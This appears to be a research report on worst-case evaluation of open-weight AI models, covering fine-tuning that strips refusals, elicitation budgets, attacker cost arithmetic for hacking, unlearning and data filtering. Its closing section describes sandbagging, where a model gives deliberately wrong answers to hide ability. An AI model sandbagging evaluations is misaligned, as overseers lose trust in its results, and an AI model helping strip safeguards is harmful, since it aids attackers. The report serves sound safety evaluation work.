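OpenAI hoped other developers would use its study as guidance, but the study has no obvious successor on the same scale. The well-known tests of later models mostly measure how easily a user can get past refusals, or how capable a model is without further training.

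The closest case is an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 from April 2026, by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions. An expert reduced the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%, with about ten hours' work and less than $500 of computing, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. This corresponds to the first part of OpenAI's procedure, at less than a thousandth of the budget OpenAI assumed. Removing refusals accounted for a good part of the biology gain in gpt-oss-120b. If Kimi K2.5 is similar, an attacker could get much of the worst-case gain in biology for a few hundred dollars. The experiment doesn't show how much specialist training would add.

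Some leading open models don't need fine-tuning to remove refusals. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An ordinary test of such a model already gives close to a helpful-only score. A worst-case test would still have to measure what an attacker could add with training, tools and data.

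UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, did not report any fine-tuning in their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. Besides the simulated corporate network, they tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model in cybersecurity a month earlier. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Its results are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve, and they don't show how much more an attacker with a million dollars could achieve.

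Kimi K3 also shows how quickly small improvements can add up. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 got six steps further and once completed the whole attack. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss-120b had failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks. The networks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning couldn't produce a competent attacker clearly applied to a weaker generation of models.

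Open models have also improved at the general agent work that limited gpt-oss-120b. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. On Amazon's own set of software engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 at 55.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8%. These tasks don't measure hacking, but they require a model to use tools well and keep working towards a goal, which gpt-oss-120b often failed to do. This is another reason to repeat the cybersecurity fine-tuning on a current model.

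Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and reports that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release. It doesn't mention fine-tuning the model for the worst case, but it refers readers to a model card for detailed results, so Meta may still have run this test. It also invites developers to fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Extra safety training protects users who leave the weights unchanged, but assessing the risk when people modify them would require evidence of how long that training lasts under attack and what the model can do without it.

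Meta could have made a strong argument from marginal risk, that releasing Muse Spark Open would add little to the danger from models already available. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, an American model announced the same week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. Almost any Western developer could then make the same argument. If every developer does, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest. The argument also works only if somebody has measured how dangerous the leading models are in the worst case.

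Worst-case testing also has to cover models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who can fine-tune such a model on public biological data, or extract information that the model holds internally but doesn't output. These models don't hold conversations, so removing refusals is irrelevant and the evaluations have to concentrate on what the attacker can add.

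Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if AI kept improving at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. Researchers have proposed several such defences. A defence succeeds if the attacker can't make the model comply with harmful requests, or can do so only by ruining its general ability. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences erode when an attacker continues training. A developer who relies on one therefore has to test it against an attacker who keeps training after the first run fails.

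## How much does more elicitation effort raise the score?

Every pre-mitigation score depends on the effort behind it. That effort includes the computing power and examples used for fine-tuning, the work on the scaffold, the number of attempts at each task, the tokens allowed per attempt, and the evaluator's time. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would spend at least a million dollars retraining the model. An attacker might get less out of it with a tenth of that budget, or more with ten times as much.

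### Reading a score as a point on a curve

In a July post on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) treats the score as a function of the money, tokens or time used. If the score levels off early, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If it is still rising when the evaluator stops, it is a lower bound, and readers need to know both the budget and how fast the score was rising at that point.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, measure the steepness over the last doubling of the token budget:

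slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if its score kept rising at the same rate. A slope below one point counts as weak growth. A model that goes from 50% to 52% over the last doubling of tokens has a slope of 2 / log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points, so the evaluator stopped too early to find its limit.

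METR warns that an agent's results halfway through a long run may not match its results from a short one. An agent may plan differently for a week of work than for a day. Ideally, the evaluator tells the agent its budget and how the task will be scored.

Two developers' scores on the same test may not be comparable if they allowed different numbers of attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists how many attempts evaluators allowed in their published hacking tests. OpenAI gave 12 attempts per challenge to o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic gave 30 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes gave 10 to o1. If one success is enough, a model with a 2% chance of solving each challenge on every independent attempt would score about 18% with 10 attempts, 22% with 12 and 45% with 30.

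### The first estimates, from 2023 and 2024

A better prompt and a better scaffold are hard to compare when they help on different tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the enhancements in their review of published results were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

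A group that could never afford to train a leading model could therefore get some of the benefits of a larger model cheaply. But the researchers ran no experiments of their own, and gains on different tasks don't necessarily combine, so two fivefold enhancements may not be worth a twenty-fivefold increase.

METR (2024) measured the effect directly on 195 moderately easy tasks for agents, including programming, fixing servers and answering difficult questions. The raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them with a simple scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training as an assistant, completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, had the model propose eight actions at each step, and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best one. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not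 statistically significant.

OpenAI's training had helped about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR took this as support for its advice to fine-tune a model in basic agent skills before testing it, and thought large gains beyond that might be hard to get. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version of GPT-4, and more work on it would have narrowed the gap with the released version. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service, and full access to the weights might have raised the final score.

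Changing the scaffold can also lower a model's score. The same model did noticeably worse with two popular open-source agent scaffolds than with METR's simple one.

### What an attacker could add for $36

Wei and colleagues gave an imaginary attacker a fixed budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which they priced at less than $36. The attacker had an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and no help from experts or stronger models. The test was 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high-school students, and the attacker could practice on another 54.

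| Method | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts again, up to ten times | Large gains that shrink with each attempt |
| Longer attempts | Allows up to 30 rounds of commands instead of 10 | Large gains, though the model often gets stuck repeating one command |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite its instructions after each failure | The largest gain for the budget |
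| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on 33 of its own successful attempts | Better on new challenges after five passes through the data |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its own scaffold | Some better designs, with erratic progress |

Without these methods, the model solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. The best method improved on that by more than 40%, which implies a score above 81%. With only 36 challenges, that means solving eight or nine more. Part of the gain comes from extra attempts, since the baseline allows one and the improved score allows several.

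The self-training result shows that more fine-tuning isn't always better. After ten passes through the 33 examples, the model did better on single attempts at the practice challenges, but it did worse than the five-pass version when it had many attempts, because its answers had become more alike. An evaluator who chooses a fine-tuned version by its single-attempt score may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with many attempts.

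### Tokens per attempt

AISI and the security company Irregular found that hacking agents had become much better at using large token budgets. Before November 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models' performance kept improving up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so most attackers could afford it.

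AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. It gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the capability threshold were 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. To gain another 25 points beyond 30%, it would need 1.25 billion tokens, which is 25 times the 50 million budget.

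AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI post. A low token limit affects long tasks most, since the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. None of the models tested completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

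The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues ran similar tests outside cybersecurity, on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the average gain when they raised the budget from the top of the range evaluators typically use.

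| Test | Tokens per attempt | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

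The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are partly due to high starting scores. AISI reports that scores on the two together rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

These scores are generous in one respect. Each model could submit many answers in a single run, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

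### Where extra effort did little

Some well-funded scaffolds have added nothing measurable. In February, METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

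This doesn't prove that the models had reached their limit. Both products are mainly for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. METR thought that small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, could moderately improve the results.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Setting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to high reasoning effort lowered its average score by 1.0 points, well within the margin of error. However, the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, so this was a weak test of whether more computing power would help.

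The benefit can also differ within one field. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack and defence in cybersecurity. Success on offensive challenges rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best results on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. An evaluator who had seen only the defensive results might have set too low a budget for the offensive challenges.

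Intuition is a poor guide to when scores will level off. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr), METR staff recall expecting early models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Single attempts did, but when the staff let the models start again and kept the best result, the score continued to rise as they collected more data. They also point to a test that gives agents ten hours to train a small model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher.

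### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. An attacker would need 35 attempts for an even chance. If an attempt costs $10, as in AISI's tests, the expected cost of a success is $10 / 0.02, or $500.

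An evaluator can easily miss an ability like this. With a 2% success rate, ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the evaluator would need 149 attempts that all fail.

The formula works for one task with a known success rate. It can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks, because a 2% average might mean that the model has a small chance of success on every task or that it can reliably do one task in fifty.

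| How the 2% average arises | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance on every task | 18% | 87% |
| 4% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 17% | 49% |
| 20% chance on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 9% | 10% |
| Certain success on one task in fifty, none on the rest | 2% | 2% |

Real results fall somewhere between these cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR data in which models tried the same tasks several times. A model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Models tend to be either good or bad at a particular task, so retrying helps less than the formula predicts from an average score.

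An attacker with a fixed token budget can make one long attempt or many short ones, and the better choice depends on how successes are spread across tasks. In AISI's illustration, the success rate is 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so 25 short attempts use as many tokens as one long one. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, and short attempts would be better. If the 5% came from a few easy tasks, 25 short attempts would still solve only about 5% of the tasks, and one long attempt would be better.

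McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off by comparing one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the share of problems solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse. An evaluator who tries only one of these approaches may therefore underestimate the model.

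### Recognising a success, and surviving a failure

Repeated attempts are useful only if the attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, because they either get into the system or don't. Someone who gets ten different laboratory procedures from a model may have to try each one, which takes time and materials and may be dangerous.

In *InfoOrgBench*, picking the best of three runs with the answer key raised the average score by 4.5 points. Without the key, combining the runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2 points, and combining them by majority vote raised it by 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that submitting more answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Scores from many attempts are therefore closer to the real risk in hacking, where attackers can more easily check whether an attempt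 worked, than in biology.

The relevant score also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker who has copied a program onto their own computer can study it for as long as they like. But a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a company may block the attacker's address. For targets of the second kind, Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets one attempt, so the relevant figure is the single-attempt score after any preparation, such as building a copy of the target and practising on it.

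Most real targets probably allow some failures. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or get caught will succeed with probability:

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

With a 2% success rate per attempt, the attacker eventually succeeds 67% of the time if defenders notice 1% of failures. The figure drops to 17% if they notice 10%, and to 4% if they notice half.

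The formula assumes that the attacker wants to get into one particular system. A criminal who will accept any victim can instead try each of 100 companies once, and a failure at one may not warn the others. The chance of at least one success could then be close to 87%, the figure for independent attempts.

### How effort changes the verdict

A developer that uses a safety margin treats a model as below a capability threshold only if:

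measured score + safety margin < threshold

A hypothetical company sets its threshold at 30% on a set of hacking tasks. Its model's score rises three points each time the token budget doubles and six points with fine-tuning. The most capable attacker in the threat model could fine-tune the model and use 64 million tokens on each attempt. The table compares a fixed ten-point margin with one that covers all the points this attacker could add beyond the company's own test.

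| Effort in the company's test | Score | Score plus fixed margin | Score plus attacker's further gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens, no fine-tuning | 12% | 22%, below | 12 + 21 = 33%, above |
| 16 million tokens, no fine-tuning | 21% | 31%, above | 21 + 12 = 33%, above |
| 16 million tokens, with fine-tuning | 27% | 37%, above | 27 + 6 = 33%, above |

With the fixed margin, the model passes after a moderate effort and fails after a greater one, so the company is better off testing less. The other margin is larger for weaker tests, so the verdict is the same however much effort the company makes. The company would also need to allow for chance if it had only a few test tasks.

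From the first test alone, the company couldn't have known that each doubling added three points or that fine-tuning added six. It would have to test the model at several budgets and fine-tune at least one version to find out.

### Estimating a margin

The most direct method is to extend the model's own score curve to the budget a likely attacker would have. This works best when the score has risen in regular steps between the tested budgets and the attacker's budget isn't far beyond the last one. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones, but it lists the reliability of such forecasts as an open question.

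A curve for tokens doesn't show the effect of better scaffolds or training methods. A developer can estimate that effect using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would raise scores by the same amount. If it expects later enhancements to raise scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, it can check how much scores rose between earlier models trained with different amounts. If each doubling added eight points, a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings, would give a margin of about 19 points. The estimate is rough because an enhancement may help much more with hacking than with the tasks used to estimate its compute-equivalent gain.

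METR's example protocol from 2024 calls for an adjustment like this before the developer compares a score with its threshold. A developer that plans to train a larger version has to allow for the effect of the extra training, and one that plans to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by others. METR had no precise rule but suggested a very cautious starting point. If a model's time horizon was below one hour, METR thought that releasing it, or scaling it up by as much as four times, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI.

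### Why a margin goes out of date

A margin set in 2024 would be too small for many models today. When METR tested GPT-4, performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, so an evaluator could reasonably have added no margin for larger token budgets. By 2026, AISI was finding new successes on hacking tasks between 10 million and 50 million tokens, which a margin based on GPT-4 would not have covered.

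Some gains may instead shrink with newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across several attempts generally helped newer models less than older ones. A company that reused an older model's allowance for repeated attempts might therefore overestimate a newer model's risk. It would need to re-estimate each allowance for every new model.

A margin also goes out of date if the developer changes the model after the test. After AISI first assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint. That checkpoint was the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

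A margin can become too small as tokens get cheaper, even if the model stays the same and nobody invents a better method. Suppose the price of tokens halves every year and each doubling of the token budget adds three points to the score. An attacker who spends the same amount of money then gains three points a year and uses up a ten-point margin in less than four years.

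## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A safety margin allows for ability that a test missed, but an evaluator who fine-tunes a model can make the opposite mistake and measure ability that the model gained from the fine-tuning. Suppose a model finds the error in 20% of a set of faulty laboratory procedures, and in 45% after its developer trains it on several thousand similar procedures. The model may already have had the skill and needed only some practice with the task, or it may have learned the skill from the examples. If it learned the skill from the examples, 45% overstates what anyone could get out of the model without similar training.

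Part of the gain that Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-120b's biology scores came from removing refusals, which brings out what a model already knows. The rest could include knowledge the model had trouble using and knowledge it learned during fine-tuning.

### Measuring what the training supplied

Researchers call it elicitation when fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has, and teaching when the model has to learn it. Scores alone can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model can start and finish with the same scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much information a model absorbs from the training data. If the ability is already there, a little information may be enough to bring it out. In their example, "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies to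 "What is 2 + 2?", and a model that can already add may need only one training example to settle which kind of reply to give.

Their measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the probability that the model gives to each correct answer just before training on it. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one sixteenth costs 4 bits. For *n* training examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

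Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first answer, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on. *L* is the average loss on answers to new questions after training.

Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and end at 1 bit. The first already has the ability, and its loss drops to 1 bit after five examples. The second has to learn the ability, and its loss falls evenly over 100 examples. After 100 examples, the first has absorbed 15 bits and the second 150. The table shows EDL per training example for different amounts of training.

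| Training examples | Ability already present | Ability learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 100 | 0.15 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.015 bits | 0.15 bits |

The figure falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits an ability, but rises at first when fine-tuning teaches one, because the model has to see a good deal of material before it gets better at new questions. Donoway and colleagues report this difference in models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

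They also tried teaching a model a related skill first, such as multiplication. A task that had required teaching then began to look like elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information. This is stronger evidence than the curves alone because the researchers knew which models had the skill. *Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

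Another approach is to count how many parameters the training has to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues trained only a small random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to 50% of the gap between the raw model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes and 10,000 hold 40 kilobytes. That is very little room for new knowledge, so most of the improvement probably came from what the model had already learned. Some may have come from learning the answer format.

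The line between revealing an ability and teaching it is blurry. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. Strong performance often took a program of megabytes to gigabytes with raw models, but less than a kilobyte could be enough after post-training. A developer's own training can therefore make a hard-to-reach ability easy to reach. An evaluator who says a model "already has" an ability should say which version they tested and how much training it took to bring the ability out.

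### Hidden facts and missing facts

An evaluator can also check whether the gain carries over to questions whose answers the training could not have taught. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, then retrained it on 628 of the facts they had tried to remove and tested it on 157 others.

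Deeb and Roger chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. Retraining a model on 628 of them should not help it with the other 157 unless those are still in its weights. For facts from the original training, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge was still there. The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, guessing alone would count as a recovery of 42%.

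In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning the knowledge in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. On WMDP's biology questions, excluding those that other models could answer from the choices alone, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43% and the one trained on the strongly filtered data scored 35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

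The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The models substantially resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

A filtered model and an unlearned one can both score poorly before fine-tuning, but the filtered model needs far more training to recover. Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models for six passes over 628 questions. If each question was about 100 tokens long, that came to less than 400,000 tokens, roughly 1/800 of what O'Brien and colleagues used on filtered models. The models and tests differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

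*Deep Ignorance* doesn't show that filtered knowledge is out of reach. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run many more, and that other attacks might work better than theirs. The models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. None of the defences they tried stopped attacks that combined fine-tuning with such a passage.

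### Why halving the biology data made no visible difference

OpenAI also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training data by about half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but was trained without this cut. They gave o4-mini the same training to stop it from refusing requests. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no visible effect.

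This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because randomly halving a dataset leaves most of its facts in place. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. A model might learn the fact less reliably from five documents than from ten, but it could still learn it. A filter that looks for the subject, by contrast, may remove all ten documents.

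The tests also differ. *Deep Ignorance* measures knowledge of specific facts, while several of OpenAI's tests involve troubleshooting, which also draws on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on a small set of documents.

OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed mainly in their data, whereas OpenAI compared two separately developed models, whose other differences could have masked a modest effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous biology. If o4-mini had a similar filter, the comparison doesn't measure how well the filter worked.

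Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not get quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology documents. That is plausible if the documents mostly repeat what the model has already seen, but less so if they cover subjects that a filter removed almost entirely from its training data.

### Controls for a fine-tuned score

The simplest control is to fine-tune the model on unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to compare their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Training on WikiText quickly undid the circuit breaking. WikiText contained no specialist biothreat material, so the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change.

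Unrelated text may not bring out every hidden ability, so the evaluator can also give the relevant training to a model known to lack the ability. Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which confirmed that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers. The evaluator can also try the training on a model with an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden behind a password, as Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) did in *The Elicitation Game*. If the training doesn't bring out that ability, it probably isn't a good way to find hidden abilities in other models.

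For an ordinary capability test, the evaluator can give a weaker model the same training and compare the scores. If the weaker model reaches the same score, the training probably supplied much of what the test measures. If only the stronger model improves, it may have had the ability already, or it may just learn faster.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested 56 raw models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After adjusting for the computing power used in the models' original training, they found that models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, the newer models' advantage disappeared, so it had apparently come from more practice with that type of task.

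Practice with a test's format can also raise a score without adding dangerous knowledge. To test for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with biothreat terms. Both models improved by about two points on the biology questions, and the gap between them remained. The filtered model's low score was therefore probably due to missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with multiple choice.

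Learning curves are harder to interpret when a model is learning both the format and the subject, because it usually learns the format first, and the quick early gain resembles elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also suggest training on randomly shuffled answers, which should bring EDL close to zero because they leave nothing useful to learn. Their method covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, so evaluators can't directly apply it to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

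### Test tasks that share no content with the training

Held-out tasks are useful only if they differ enough from the training tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Removing the overlapping items may not be enough. Work on *soft contamination* examines how training on reworded test questions can also improve a model's answers to other questions of the same type.

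Training tasks can also show the model the method it needs for the test. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience, uses groups of five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same business, so that agents can apply what they learned. But if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure in the test, a higher score after training may only show that the agent copied a template.

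Carry-over is the clearest evidence of earlier learning when the test covers facts. A model can't work out an unrelated birthday from 628 others, so a correct answer has to come from earlier training. But a newly learned skill should also carry over to new tasks. If a model practises on one set of faulty procedures and improves on another, the gain is real, but the model could have acquired it during fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, where it is hard to find two sets of tasks for which practice on one doesn't help with the other. Most tests of hacking and laboratory troubleshooting have the same problem, so the evaluator has to rely more on comparison models and on how much training the gain required.

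### When the difference matters

An attacker with an open-weight model can either elicit an ability or teach it, so a high score after fine-tuning is a warning in both cases. The cost to the attacker matters more than which of the two happened. If expert-written examples cost $20 each, an ability that takes 50 examples would cost $1,000 to reach, which a lone amateur might be able to afford. An ability that takes 50,000 examples would cost $1 million, which would use up the minimum budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

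Computing power may be the smaller part of that cost. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost less than $140 at $4 per chip-hour. The data is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests, and expect truly hazardous material to take more expertise to assemble. But once somebody publishes a suitable dataset, later attackers don't have to pay for it. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore report how much training its model resisted, and on what data.

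Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters more for a closed model with secure weights, because customers might reach an existing ability with a better prompt but generally can't repeat training that taught a new one. They could still paste missing information into a prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find that information could also read it themselves, so the model may add less.

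An evaluator of a closed model can limit how much the training can teach. Redwood Research's essay on elicitation notes that fine-tuning can adjust any part of a model, or just a soft prompt, a short series of trained numbers added to the model's input. If training only a soft prompt raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. If the score barely moves, the ability may be missing, or the change may have been too small to bring it out. The evaluator can then train more of the model and report any larger gain separately, with the amount of data it took.

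Developers have the most reason to limit fine-tuning when they suspect that a model is hiding an ability, because a newly learned ability could look like a hidden one.

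## Can fine-tuning expose an ability that a model withholds?

An evaluator can count refusals and adjust the score for them. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it looked for refusals using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. It counted each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper bound on the score. The commentary *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that this adjustment explains the few large jumps in Astra's biology results.

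Counting refusals as successes doesn't correct for deliberately wrong answers, because they look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 20 and gets 50 wrong. Counting the refusals as successes gives an upper bound of 50%. But if the model knew the answers to 25 of the questions it got wrong, it might be able to score 75%, and the results wouldn't show this. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is so hard to detect because it means underperforming relative to an ability that the evaluator may not know.

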